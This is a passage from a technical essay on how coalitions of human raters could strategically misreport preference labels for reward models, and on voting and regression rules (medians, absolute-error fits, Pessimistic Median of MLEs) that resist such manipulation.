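The right-hand side is the number of wins from comparisons within $S$, which must go to members of $S$. The inequality only needs to be checked for the rival with the least room, the two rivals with the least room, and so on. In the example, $t=1$ and each rival has room for one more win, so together they have room for exactly the three wins that their three comparisons produce. Ranked ballots must satisfy the same inequalities, but satisfying them isn't enough, as the tenth rater's failure with a ranking shows.

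*Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2015) provides a close precedent for other rules, namely versions of Copeland that differ in how much a tied contest is worth. If a tie is worth either nothing or as much as a win, computing a manipulation is NP-hard when votes must be rankings but easy when they may be cyclic. The proof for ties worth a full win also uses network flow. If a tie is worth any other amount except half a win, the problem is NP-hard even with cyclic votes, so allowing cycles does not make every rule easy to manipulate.

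Allowing labels to form cycles doesn't make a manipulation easier to compute if each rater's labels carry a fixed weight. With three responses there is only one pair of rivals, which can't form a cycle, so the weighted Borda problem is as hard as before. This difficulty matters less when raters have extra influence because they label the same pair several times, since they can split those labels between the two responses. Even weights that can't be split make the computation seriously difficult only when they are very large numbers. With smaller weights, a computer can list the totals that the coalition can reach.

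A developer might look for cycles in each rater's labels, but honest raters produce them too. Menton and Singh describe a man renting a car who will pay a little more to go from a compact to a midsize, or from a midsize to a full-size, but who chooses the compact over the full-size because the price difference is too great. Noise also creates cycles. If a truthful rater follows the Bradley–Terry model and values three responses equally, a quarter of the rater's label triples are cyclic. If the three scores are spaced one unit apart, about 13% still are.

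### One agreed aim in the linear model

The calculation is even simpler in Wojtowicz and colleagues' linear model of pooled training. Suppose a coalition agrees to maximise a weighted sum of its members' welfare, and let $\theta_C$ be the same weighted sum of their preference weights. If training and deployment use the same queries, the previous section's formula for the change in one member's welfare also gives the change in the coalition's objective, with $\theta_C$ in place of that member's weights.

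Each query contributes a separate term to that formula, so the coalition can choose its best label for each query separately. Every member marks the first response if the coalition's combined stake in the query, $\alpha_z^\top\theta_C$, is positive and the second if it is negative. Each member therefore labels as an honest rater with the coalition's combined preferences would. For a lone rater, $\theta_C$ is the rater's own weights, so the best plan is to label honestly.

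The two-rater pact from the section on vote trading follows from this rule. If the two members' welfare counts equally, their combined stake in "yes" is 2 on each query, so both should label both queries "yes". The members must agree on how much each person's welfare counts, which is a bargaining problem rather than a computational one. A lopsided choice can leave one of them worse off than honest labeling would.

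This plan is simple, but a developer should worry more that the coalition can carry it out without knowing anyone else's labels, and that its members would look unusually reliable in a consistency check. Their labels follow a single set of preferences, so they never form a cycle.

The formula is exact only under the model's conditions. If the developer adds a standard penalty on large weights, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the system's impact shifts by the strength of the penalty times the fitted weights. The best plan also changes if users ask different queries from those in training. For that case, they approximate the effect of giving slightly more weight to one rater's answer on one query. The approximation multiplies the gap between that answer and the model's prediction by a measure of how much the query matters for welfare. A coalition small enough to leave the fitted model nearly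 unchanged could still judge its labels one by one, but it would have to know the fitted model, which depends on everyone else's labels.

### Neural reward models

Most reward models for language systems also adjust their features during training. Wojtowicz and colleagues say their guarantees then hold only approximately. To find the best set of false labels, a coalition would have to predict how each set it might submit would change the trained model. That is very hard in the worst case, since even fitting a small neural network exactly is NP-hard.

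This hardness gives little protection, because a coalition only needs labels that help, not the best possible ones. Developers face the same hardness when they train large networks, and they succeed because a good fit is enough. Researchers can estimate how individual training examples affect a neural network without retraining it for each one, but the estimates can be poor, and they require access to the model and its data. Ordinary raters lack that access, so keeping the model and data secret hinders them more than the difficulty of the computation does.

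A group of raters may not need to calculate a manipulation. If its members label according to their combined preferences, they follow the plan that is best in the linear model, and they can do this without access to the reward model or its training data. How close this plan comes to the best one for a neural reward model is unknown, and would depend on how well a linear model describes what the network learns from their labels.

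### What the coalition does not know

The results for ranked ballots assume that the coalition knows every other vote. Davies and colleagues mention the usual defence, that partial knowledge can only make the calculation harder. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) studies whether manipulators can find votes that succeed whatever the missing information is. With one manipulator, this is still easy for most rules, but for Copeland it becomes as hard as an NP-hard problem, even if each honest vote leaves the order of at most ten pairs of candidates undetermined.

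Raters can do without such a guarantee, because labels that help on average may be worth submitting. Suppose a rater wants to promote one of ten responses but doesn't know which of the nine rivals is strongest. The rater can then avoid helping any rival much. A ranking that puts the promoted response first must still give one rival eight wins, but separate labels for each pair can give every rival four. If members are asked for rankings, two of them can reach the same average by listing the rivals in opposite orders. Missing information hurts the coalition more when it wants to push down one particular response, since members who misjudge which response is leading waste their false labels.

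Raters also don't usually choose their comparisons. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), a study of public language model rankings based on users' votes, finds that strategic voting is easiest when people can skip comparisons that don't involve the model they want to promote. It recommends that leaderboards stop users from viewing many comparisons without voting on them. A developer can similarly assign comparisons at random and limit how many each rater may skip. This reduces the number of useful labels a coalition can supply, but it doesn't make the calculation hard, because a flow problem with fewer wins to share out is just as easy to solve.

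Being allowed to leave options unranked can help a coalition in a similar way. In *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (2014), Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra report that manipulation becomes easy in a version of the Borda count where voters may leave their lower choices tied and the tied options get no points. Each member can then give points only to the coalition's favourite. They also found that manipulating Copeland with weighted votes and four options remains NP-hard even when voters may leave options unranked.

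A developer can restore the ranking constraint by asking each rater to rank all the responses to a prompt, which would stop the tenth rater in the earlier example. But most prompts have only a few responses, so computational hardness gives little protection. With four responses and the favourite in first place, each member has six possible ballots, so two members have 36 combinations to try. Yang and Guo's exact method for two members takes $4^m$ steps for $m$ rivals, ignoring smaller factors. For ten rivals that is about a million steps, which a computer can run very quickly.

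The developer, unlike the raters, sees all the labels and can use the same calculation to find prompts where a small coalition could change the result. Gaspers and colleagues point out that because manipulation is easy to compute under Schulze's rule, officials can similarly tell when they have collected enough votes to declare a winner. For separate labels, the inequalities above give the number of additional raters needed to bring any response level with the leader. In the earlier example with 100 raters, where A has 152 wins, B has 148 and C has none, it would take two additional raters for B and 100 for C.

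## Voting rules that no group can manipulate, and the conditions they need

A coalition can usually find useful false labels without much computation, so a developer who wants the voting rule itself to prevent manipulation needs one under which no group can gain by misreporting together. Any such rule is also strategyproof, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies and leaves little besides dictatorships and votes between two options. To use other rules, the developer has to find a question on which raters' preferences follow a known pattern, let the rule return a lottery or several winners, or accept a weaker guarantee based on a narrower definition of gain.

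### The median on a line

Suppose raters disagree only about how long answers should be, and their preferences are single-peaked. This means each rater has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further its length is from that ideal, in either direction.

If five raters' ideal lengths are 50, 100, 200, 300 and 800 words, the mean is 290 and the median is 200. If the developer uses the mean, the first two raters can both report 0 and lower it to 260, which is closer to what each of them wants. The same false reports leave the median at 200, because it depends only on how many reports fall on each side of it.

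No group can gain by misreporting under the median rule. To prove this, let $n$ be odd and let $m$ be the median of the honest reports, so at least $(n+1)/2$ raters have ideals of $m$ or less. If a coalition raises the median above $m$, fewer than $(n+1)/2$ reports can still be $m$ or less. At least one member whose ideal is $m$ or less must therefore have reported a number above $m$. That member prefers $m$ to every longer length, so the change hurts them. The same argument with the directions reversed covers a coalition that lowers the median. Any coalition that changes the median therefore harms one of its own members, so the median meets even the strong form of group-strategyproofness.

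With an even number of raters there are two middle reports, and averaging them, as is usual, breaks the guarantee because a rater can gain by misreporting. If four raters want 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, the average of the middle two is 250. The rater who wants 200 can bring it down to 200 by reporting 100. Chen and colleagues avoid this by always taking the lower middle report or always taking the upper one.

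Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median belongs to a larger family. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017), in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*, state the result for rules that treat raters alike and can produce every point on the line. Under single-peaked preferences, such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it has the form

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\operatorname{median}\{x_1,\dots,x_n,\;p_1,\dots,p_{n-1}\},$$

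where the $x_i$ are the reported ideals and the $p_j$ are values that the developer fixes in advance, often called phantom voters. All these rules are safe against groups too. The proof above still works, since the fixed values never move and a coalition can shift the result only through its own members' reports.

The developer can use the fixed values to choose how much weight extreme opinions carry. If half of them are at each end of the scale, the result is the ordinary median. If all of them are at the bottom, the result is the shortest length anyone reports. Spreading them evenly makes the rule behave more like an average. For five raters and a scale from 0 to 1,000 words, the evenly spread values are 200, 400, 600 and 800. If two of the five raters wanted 1,000 words and the other three wanted 0, the result would be 400, the same as the mean. With the original ideals, the result is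 300, close to the mean of 290, and the first two raters still gain nothing by reporting 0.

### When safety against one rater extends to groups

The median protects against manipulation by groups as well as by a lone rater. As vote trading showed, some rules protect only against a lone rater. Barberà, Berga and Moreno published a condition in 2010 under which any rule that protects against a lone rater also protects against groups, and they restated it in a 2017 survey.

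Take one combination of honest preferences and two possible results, $y$ and $z$, and consider only the raters who prefer $y$ to $z$. Say that rater $i$ covers rater $j$ if $j$ likes $y$ more than anything that $i$ likes no better than $z$. In symbols,

$$L(R_i,z)\subseteq \bar L(R_j,y),$$

where $L(R_i,z)$ contains the options that $i$ likes no better than $z$, and $\bar L(R_j,y)$ contains those that $j$ likes strictly less than $y$. The condition, known as sequential inclusion, requires that of any two of these raters at least one covers the other, and that one-way covering never runs in a circle. It has to hold for every pair of results. If it holds for every combination of preferences that raters might have, then every strategyproof rule for those preferences is group-strategyproof in the weak form.

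To see why, suppose a coalition could move the result from $z$ to $y$, which all its members prefer. Suppose also that they switch to their false reports one at a time, starting with a member who covers all the others. Since the rule is strategyproof, the first member likes the new result no better than $z$. Because that member covers the others, they all like the new result less than $y$. The same step then applies to the remaining members, with the new result in place of $z$. When only one member is left, reporting truthfully gives that member a result they like less than $y$, and lying gives them $y$, which a strategyproof rule never allows.

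Barberà (2008) explains in *Group strategy-proof social choice functions* that single-peaked preferences meet the condition. Let $y$ be 100 words and $z$ be 300. Raters who prefer 100 to 300 like all lengths above 300 even less, and may also like some lengths well below 100 no better than 300. These raters differ only in where that lower region ends, so the sets of lengths they like no better than 300 fit inside one another, and a rater with a smaller set covers a rater with a larger one. The condition still holds if some single-peaked preferences never occur in the pool.

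It fails when raters decide several separate questions. Barberà's example concerns two candidates for a club, but it also works for two features of a chatbot. Suppose two raters vote on whether the chatbot should tell jokes and whether it should add disclaimers, and one vote is enough to adopt either feature. Rater 1 wants only jokes, rater 2 wants only disclaimers, and both would rather have neither feature than both. If they vote honestly, the chatbot gets both features. If they agree to vote against both, it gets neither, which both raters prefer. Here $y$ is "neither" and $z$ is "both". Rater 1 doesn't cover rater 2, because rater 1 likes disclaimers alone even less than both features, while disclaimers alone are rater 2's favourite. Rater 2 doesn't cover rater 1 either.

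This pact would be hard to sustain, because rater 1 could break it and get jokes alone. Barberà and colleagues studied quota rules, under which a feature needs a fixed number of votes, and asked which ones prevent every profitable pact that no single member would want to leave. With four or more voters, only two quotas do so, a single vote and unanimity. Under either, a member who regrets a false vote can undo its effect without anyone else's help. Neither suits a pool of hundreds of raters, because one person could add any feature under the first or block one under the second.

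*On the relation between Preference Reversal and Strategy-Proofness* (Rao, Basile and Rao, 2021) proves that strategyproofness against one person implies the weak group form whenever a rule has at most three possible results, even if voters may be indifferent between some of them. It proves the same when each voter may hold any single-peaked preference. In both cases, if the result changes from $a$ to $b$, at least one voter must have gone from finding $a$ at least as good as $b$ to reporting that $b$ is at least as good as $a$. The proof for the median relied on such a voter.

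Barberà gives a theorem that shortens the check for somewhat larger sets of results. If a rule has $k$ possible results and depends only on preferences among them, and no group of up to $k-2$ raters can manipulate it, then no larger group can either. A developer choosing among four levels of strictness would therefore only have to rule out manipulation by single raters and pairs.

### When raters report a range

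A developer might ask raters for a range instead of a single number. The range could be the shortest and longest acceptable answer, the least and most cautious acceptable reply to a medical question, or a score such as "between 6 and 8 out of 10". Yu studies how to combine such reports when each rater has an ideal range and prefers one range to another if both its ends are closer to those of the ideal range.

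If the number of raters is odd, the developer can take the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends of their ranges, which always gives a valid range. This rule is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting alone. It also treats raters alike and is efficient, meaning that no other range would suit some rater better without suiting another worse. It is the only rule with all three properties, and no rule has all three when the number of raters is even.

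A group can manipulate the rule if each member accepts a larger error at one end of the range in exchange for a smaller error at the other. Suppose three raters each report a range of acceptable lengths in words. Rater 1 cares twice as much about an error at the lower end as about an equal error at the upper end, and rater 2 has the opposite preference.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Result |
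|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 100–300 | 200–400 | 240–260 | 200–300 |
| Raters 1 and 2 lie | 100–400 | 100–400 | 240–260 | 100–400 |

Rater 1 gets their ideal lower end but gives up their ideal upper end, and rater 2 does the reverse. Each ends up 100 words closer to their ideal at the end they care about more, and 100 words further from it at the other end. Rater 3, who wanted a narrow range, gets a much wider one.

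Yu proves that, for two or more raters, no rule that depends only on their ideal ranges is efficient, treats raters alike and is group-strategyproof. The result uses the weak form of group-strategyproofness, so every such rule that is efficient and treats raters alike sometimes lets a coalition make all its members better off. The group-strategyproof rules of this kind either respond to only one rater's report or fix one end of the range in advance and let the reports determine the other. If they must also treat raters alike, they fix one end and apply a generalised median to the other. The raters are then choosing a point on a line again, but the fixed end stays where it is even if everyone wants to move it.

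### Rules that return several winners

A rule can also return a set of winners and leave the final choice open. Whether a group can manipulate such a rule depends on when a voter counts one set as better than another. Under a very cautious standard that Jerry Kelly proposed in 1977, a voter gains from a change of set only if they find everything in the new set at least as good as everything in the old one.

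*Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (Brandt, 2010) shows that voters with strict rankings cannot gain in Kelly's sense if the rule is set-monotonic. A rule is set-monotonic if the winning set stays the same when ballots change, as long as no option overtakes a winner on anyone's ballot. One such rule is the top cycle, which selects the smallest set of options that each beat every option outside it by majority vote. Plurality voting, the Borda count and Copeland's rule fail Kelly's standard.

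The proof extends directly to groups. Suppose a coalition submits false ballots that change the winning set from $X$ to $Y$, and each member likes everything in $Y$ at least as well as everything in $X$. Construct a third ballot for each member that first lists their least favourite option in $Y$ and everything they honestly rank above it, in the order of their false ballot, and then lists the remaining options in their honest order. When these ballots replace the honest ones, no option overtakes a member of $X$, so $X$ still wins. When they replace the false ones, no option overtakes a member of $Y$, so $Y$ still wins. The same ballots can't produce two different results, so no such coalition exists.

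How much protection this gives depends on how cautious the members are. Suppose five raters rank short, medium and long answers.

- Two rank short first, then medium, then long.
- Two rank long first, then medium, then short.
- One ranks medium first, then short, then long.

Among five raters, medium answers beat both short and long ones by three votes to two, so the top cycle contains only medium. Suppose the two raters who favour short answers falsely rank long above medium. Long then beats medium by four to one, while medium still beats short and short still beats long, both by three to two, so all three lengths are in the top cycle. By Kelly's standard the two raters have not gained, because they might now get a long answer, which they like less than a medium one.

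Brandt notes that the standard describes voters who know nothing about how the final choice is made. A developer who deploys a model can't keep the method secret for long, because anyone can count how often each kind of answer appears.

Rules that meet the standard also tend to leave too many winners. In *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021) study voters who may be indifferent between options, as raters often are. They consider rules that use only the number of voters who prefer each option to each other option, and that never return an option when another is better for some voters and worse for none. If no single voter can manipulate such a rule, it must return at least one of each voter's favourite options, which does little to narrow the choice when raters' tastes vary.

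### Maximal lotteries and groups

Maximal lotteries, the rule behind idealised Nash learning, can be manipulated in the five-rater example, although *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) says they avoid some of the manipulation found in rules that don't use chance. With honest labels, the policy always gives medium answers. After the two raters lie, it gives short answers 60% of the time and medium and long answers 20% each, because long now beats medium by three votes while the other two contests have a margin of one. Each of the two raters gains if they value medium less than three-quarters of the way from long to short.

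All five raters in this example have single-peaked preferences. If the developer had asked each rater for an ideal length and taken the median, no coalition could have gained by misreporting. Pairwise labels let the two raters claim to prefer short to long and long to medium, a ranking that nobody with single-peaked preferences would have.

A coalition that is too small can hurt itself badly. In a pool of 100 with the same proportions, nine members who bury medium answers change nothing, but eleven produce a policy that gives medium and long answers 48% of the time each and short answers only 5%. Short answers become more common than long ones only when more than 20 members take part. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) points out that linear programming finds maximal lotteries efficiently, so a coalition that knows the other labels can calculate these outcomes in advance.

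What theorists can prove about maximal lotteries depends on how they define a gain. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) counts a change as a gain if a draw from the new lottery is more likely to be better than a draw from the old one than worse. By this standard, a lone voter can sometimes gain by misreporting under maximal lotteries, although the rule passes a weaker version of the test. In the example with five raters, one rater who lies alone makes all three lengths equally likely. A draw is then as likely to be worse than medium as better, so the rater does not gain. When two raters lie together, a draw is better than medium with probability 60% and worse with probability 20%, so they do gain.

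Groups are less able to manipulate the result under the cautious standard from the discussion of random dictatorship, which requires a gain under every utility function that fits a member's ranking. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner on the honest labels, meaning it beats every other response, and a coalition's false labels replace it with a lottery. The lottery must at least tie with A on the reported labels, so at least one member must have falsely marked some response in the lottery as better than A. That member now sometimes gets a response they like less than A, and under some utility functions this outweighs any benefit, so the coalition fails the standard. The argument holds for coalitions of any size, even if their labels form cycles.

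Without a Condorcet winner, maximal lotteries can fail even this standard. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* shows that if a rule uses only majority margins, always selects a Condorcet winner when there is one, and is efficient, then in some elections a voter can lie and gain under every utility function that fits their ranking. Maximal lotteries have all these properties. Pooled labels contain only the counts for each pair, so no reward model method that relies on them can select Condorcet winners, be efficient and give even this minimal protection in every election.

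### One dimension or many

Response length is probably the best candidate for a median in practice. A developer who needs one target length for a whole product can ask each rater for a number, and most people who want 200 words would presumably rather get 300 than 800.

Preferences about strictness are less certain to be single-peaked. On a question about picking locks, a rater might most want a refusal, accept a complete answer as second best, and dislike a vague half-answer most. Suppose the scale runs from 0 (refusal) to 10 (complete answer), this rater's ideal is 0, and two others want 5 and 10. If all three report honestly, the median is 5, the half-answer. By reporting 10 instead, the first rater moves the median to 10 and gets a result they prefer without coordinating with anyone. A developer can test for such preferences by asking some raters to rank several levels of strictness and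 counting how many put a middle level last.

Most feedback involves more than one dimension. Two responses to the same prompt may differ in length, tone, accuracy and caution, and a rater's label combines all of these. The developer can ask about each separately, but a rater who cares mainly about tone can then misreport their preferred length in exchange for a friend misreporting on tone. Taking the median in each dimension protects against a rater acting alone, but not against this trade. Even length has more than one dimension if the target can differ between recipes and legal questions, since raters can make the same trade across topics.

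The coincidence theorem therefore applies to a few global settings that a developer can isolate, provided the raters have nothing else to trade. A typical preference dataset has thousands of prompts and responses that differ in many ways, so it is much more like the example of the chatbot with jokes and disclaimers than like a line.

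## Learned models that use medians, and where they fail against groups

The median protects a single setting, such as one target length for a whole product, but a reward model must score many responses. Researchers have extended the median to fitted models in two ways. One method fits a single model to everyone's labels and minimises absolute errors instead of squared ones. No group can manipulate it if each person gives one number and cares about one prediction, but this is rarely true of raters. The other method fits a separate reward model for each rater and takes the median of each weight. It limits what a lone rater can gain by lying, but two raters can still gain by supporting each other's favourite feature.

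### Fitting by absolute error

Suppose three raters each see one prompt and say how long the answer should be. The developer's model assumes that length is proportional to the number of questions in the prompt, so it only has to learn the number of words per question.

| Rater | Questions in the prompt | Ideal length | Ideal words per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 300 | 150 |
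| 3 | 2 | 600 | 300 |

Least squares gives about 211 words per question, so the answer to rater 2's prompt has 422 words, but rater 2 wants 300. If rater 2 claims to want 25 words, the fit falls to 150 words per question and the answer has the 300 words rater 2 wants. The lie works because, under least squares, a label affects the fit more the further it is from the prediction.

Minimising the sum of absolute errors gives a fit of 150 words per question when everyone is honest. A label's influence on the fit now depends only on which side of the prediction it is on, so exaggerating the label doesn't increase it. Rater 2 already gets their ideal answer, and raters 1 and 3 want to move the fit in opposite directions.

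Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, proved that no group can manipulate this kind of fit. Chen and colleagues extended the proof to a wider class of objectives:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \sum_i w_i\,\big|y_i-f(x_i)\big|+h(f).$$

Here $x_i$ contains the public features of person $i$'s data point, and $y_i$ is the number that person reports. The developer sets the weights $w_i$ without looking at the reports and may add a convex penalty $h$ on complicated functions. The set of allowed functions $\mathcal F$ must also be convex, meaning any weighted average of two allowed functions is also allowed.

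If several functions tie for the lowest total, the developer chooses the one that minimises a fixed, strictly convex measure of size, such as the sum of squared coefficients. With this tie-break, the method is group-strategyproof in the strong form. Averaging the tied functions instead could break that guarantee, as with the median of an even number of reports.

To see why, suppose a coalition's false labels change the fit from $f$ to $g$ and leave no member worse off. If a member's own prediction changed, their true label must lie on the side the prediction moved towards, since otherwise the move would have hurt them. We can assume their false label lies on that side too, because replacing it with $g$'s prediction would leave $g$ as the chosen fit.

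A small step from $f$ towards $g$ brings the prediction closer to the member's true label and to their false label by the same amount, so it changes the objective equally on the honest data and on the false data. Since $f$ already fits the honest data best, the step cannot improve the fit to either dataset. Because the objective is convex, moving all the way to $g$ cannot improve the fit to the false data either, so $f$ and $g$ tie there. If the tie-break favored $g$, it would also favor some blend very close to $f$. That blend ties with $f$ on the honest data, so the tie-break would not have selected $f$ on the honest data.

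Chen and colleagues prove the same guarantee for the resistant line, an older statistical method. It splits the points into a left and a right group according to a public feature, and draws the line that makes the median error in each group zero. Two different lines cross at most once, so a new line must lie entirely above or below the old one across at least one of the groups. The argument for the median on a line then applies within that group.

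People seem to respond to these incentives. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 laboratory study by Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz that found more misreporting under least squares than under a resistant line. It also mentions the fashion chain Zara, which used store managers' shipment requests to forecast demand. Managers often inflated their requests when popular items were scarce.

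### What the protection costs in accuracy

Absolute-error fitting gives up some accuracy, at least as measured by squared error. Chen and colleagues showed that no strategyproof method can always keep its squared error below twice the least-squares minimum. Their best guarantee for ordinary absolute-error fitting was $n$ times that minimum, where $n$ is the number of people, which is almost useless for a large pool.

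Huang and colleagues closed this gap by choosing the weights differently. For a linear model with $d$ coefficients, including any intercept, they minimise

$$\sum_i \sqrt{\tau_i}\,\big|y_i-x_i^\top\beta\big|,\qquad \tau_i=x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i,$$

and break ties by choosing the smallest $\|\beta\|^2$. The matrix $X$ has one row of features for each person. The number $\tau_i$, called the leverage, is the amount by which the least-squares prediction for person $i$ moves when that person's label changes by one. The weights depend only on public features, so the method is still group-strategyproof, and its squared error is at most $d+1$ times the least-squares minimum.

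In the example, the leverages are 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, and the fit is again 150 words per question. Its squared error is 92,500, compared with about 58,900 for least squares. The ratio is 1.57, within the limit of 2 for a model with one coefficient.

The proof of the $d+1$ factor splits the errors into two parts. Let $R^2$ be the least-squares minimum. The first part, which the linear model cannot change, has squared length at most $R^2$. The length of the second part is at most the weighted absolute error, which the method minimizes. At the least-squares fit that weighted error is at most $\sqrt d\,R$, so the second part contributes at most $dR^2$, and the total is at most $(d+1)R^2$. Huang and colleagues say that ChatGPT derived this bound after they had proposed the weighted method, but the argument is short enough to check by hand.

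No strategyproof method can guarantee a smaller factor. An example with one coefficient and two raters who must agree on a single length shows this. By Moulin's formula, a strategyproof rule that treats the raters alike and can produce every length returns the median of their two reports and one fixed value. When both reports are above the fixed value, the rule returns the lower one. If the reports are $t$ words apart, the rule's total squared error is $t^2$, twice the mean's error of $t^2/2$.

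Huang and colleagues consider a model with $d$ coefficients and $d+1$ people, whose predictions must add up to zero although their labels add up to $t$. Least squares divides the mismatch equally among them and has a squared error of $t^2/(d+1)$. They prove that any strategyproof method with a bounded ratio has a squared error of $t^2$ when averaged over a very wide range of such labels, which is as large as if one person bore the whole mismatch. Choosing at random among strategyproof methods doesn't reduce this error.

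The factor matters for reward models because they have many coefficients. With 4,000 features, the guarantee allows a squared error up to 4,001 times that of least squares. This is the worst case over all features and labels, and the ratio may be far lower on typical data.

Huang and colleagues also study lotteries under which honesty is best only on average, a weaker guarantee that can allow better accuracy. If each person wants the smallest expected absolute error, one such lottery keeps the expected squared error below twice the minimum for any number of coefficients. If each person wants the smallest expected squared error, the best factor is still $d+1$, so the developer would have to know how much large errors matter to people.

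The better lottery also lacks the strong group guarantee. For a single length, it returns the mean half the time and a randomly drawn report otherwise. Suppose three raters want 100, 200 and 1,100 words. If rater 2 claims to want 100, rater 1's expected error falls from 367 words to 333, while rater 2's own stays at 300. Rater 2 can therefore help rater 1 without being worse off. This calculation is new. Huang and colleagues prove only that the lottery is safe against people who act alone.

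### How raters differ from the people in these theorems

The regression theorems fit some problems well. For example, a developer might set a default answer length for each user from public facts such as the user's language. Each user reports one ideal length and cares only about their own default, so an absolute-error fit would be safe from coordinated misreporting by any group of users. Raters who train a reward model break these conditions in several ways.

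#### Many labels from one rater

Dekel and colleagues prove that honesty is best when every person cares about a single point. Chen and colleagues note that this guarantee fails when one person controls several points. Suppose the model must answer every prompt at the same length. Rater A wants 100 words on one prompt, 400 on another and 500 on a third, while rater B wants 200 and 250 on two others.

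The absolute-error fit is the median of the five labels, 250, and rater A's three errors add up to 550 words. If A changes the label of 100 to 500, the median rises to 400 and A's errors add up to only 400 words. The honest label of 100 was lowering the median, even though A would prefer a larger number overall.

*Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (Balkanski and Zhu, 2024) describes a remedy that Dekel and colleagues found for this simple case. The developer first replaces each person's labels with the single value that fits them best, then takes the median. Rater A's labels all become 400, so A gets the best possible result without lying. The method is group-strategyproof, and its total absolute error is at most three times the minimum, which is the best guarantee possible for a deterministic strategyproof method.

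Balkanski and Zhu improve on the factor of three when the developer has an estimate of the right answer, for example from an earlier survey. They add copies of the estimate to the labels before taking the median. Adding more copies improves the method's performance when the estimate is right and worsens it when the estimate is wrong. For any $\gamma$ between 0 and 2, they guarantee a factor of $1+\gamma$ with a correct estimate and $1+4/\gamma$ with an arbitrarily bad one. At $\gamma=0.5$, these factors are 1.5 and 9. The copies serve the same purpose as the fixed values in Moulin's rules.

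These remedies cover models that predict a constant or a multiple of a single feature. A reward model that combines many features has no single best value for each rater, so there are no such values to take the median of.

#### Comparisons instead of numbers

Each comparison is a yes-or-no label, so learning from comparisons resembles classification more than regression. Balkanski and Zhu review results by Meir and colleagues for people who all label the same points and want the chosen classifier to agree with as many of their labels as possible. With three or more candidate classifiers, any deterministic strategyproof method sometimes chooses one that makes many times more errors than the best candidate, and this multiple grows in proportion to the number of people. A randomized strategyproof method can keep the multiple to at most three.

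An estimate of the right answer helps less here than in regression. Balkanski and Zhu prove that if a deterministic method uses the estimate to avoid that growth when the estimate is correct, it can do arbitrarily badly when the estimate is wrong.

#### Features that depend on the raters

The public-feature assumption holds for a linear reward model on top of a frozen language model if raters only label responses, because they then cannot change the features. It fails if raters write the prompts. It also fails if training adjusts the features, because the labels then help determine them. The proof requires a convex set of functions, which a neural network with adjustable features does not give. Huang and colleagues list non-linear models and deep learning as open problems.

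#### Raters who care about the whole policy

A rater who supplies only one label may still care how the system answers other prompts. In the earlier example of three raters and their words per question, suppose rater 2 wants 300 words for prompts with two questions and 900 for prompts with three, and cares about both equally. If rater 2 labels a two-question prompt honestly, the model fits 150 words per question, which is perfect for two questions but 450 words short for three. If rater 2 instead claims to want 600 words for two questions, the fit rises to 300 words per question, which is perfect for three questions and only 300 words too long for two.

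A rater could tell that lie alone. If the model can set each topic's length separately, a lone rater can no longer use one topic to influence another. But two raters can still trade across topics, as they can when the developer takes a median in each dimension. The theorem rules out this trade only because it assumes that neither rater cares about the other's topic.

### A separate reward model for each rater

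Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters care about the whole policy. Each of $k$ raters has weights $\theta_i$ on $d$ known features and wants the policy to produce responses that score highly under those weights. The developer collects $n$ comparisons from each rater and can therefore estimate each rater's weights separately.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods let a rater gain by lying, even when these estimates are perfect. In their example, response A has features (1/2, 1/2) and response B has features (3/4, 0). Rater 1 values only the first feature, so would prefer B.

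- One method maximises the raters' average reward. If rater 2 values only the second feature, A wins when both are honest. Rater 1 can make B win by claiming to dislike the second feature.
- The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the reward of the worst-off rater. If rater 2 values both features at 1/2, A again wins when both are honest. The same lie works here because it makes rater 1 look badly off under A.

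The Pessimistic Median of MLEs replaces the average with a median. An MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. The method has four steps.

1. Estimate each rater's weights $\hat\theta_i$ from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Draw a confidence set $C_i$ around each estimate that contains the weights behind the rater's labels with high probability. The set shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and it is wider in directions that the rater's comparisons hardly tested.
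3. Choose one weight vector from each confidence set, take the coordinate-wise median, and repeat this for every possible choice. The result is a set of plausible medians.
4. Judge each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable plausible median, and deploy the policy with the best such reward.

The last step, the pessimistic one, steers the developer away from policies that look good only because of an error in the estimates.

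### Why one rater gains little

The guarantee for a lone rater depends on a condition that Kleine Buening and colleagues call hyperrectangularity. Let $z_\pi$ be the average feature vector of policy $\pi$'s responses. The possible values of $z_\pi$ must fill a rectangular box, for example every combination of values between −1 and 1. A policy can then combine any average level of detail with any average level of jargon.

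With exact estimates, the best policy on such a box sets each feature to its maximum if the feature's median weight is positive and to its minimum if that weight is negative. Only the signs of the medians matter, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. A lone rater therefore does best by reporting honestly, as in voting by issues.

Without the box, a lone rater may gain by lying. Suppose the system must always choose between two responses, A and B, and A has one more unit of both detail and jargon than B. Three raters weight detail and jargon at (2, −4), (6, 1) and (0, −1). The medians are 2 and −1, so A wins by 1 point, although raters 1 and 3 prefer B. If rater 1 claims not to care about detail, the median weight on detail falls to 0 and B wins. The lie works because the system can't provide the detail without the jargon. Real features are often linked too, as detail is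 with length.

Real estimates also contain errors, and an error can change the sign of a median. For that case, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method is approximately strategyproof. With probability at least $1-\delta$, misreporting improves rater $i$'s expected reward by at most

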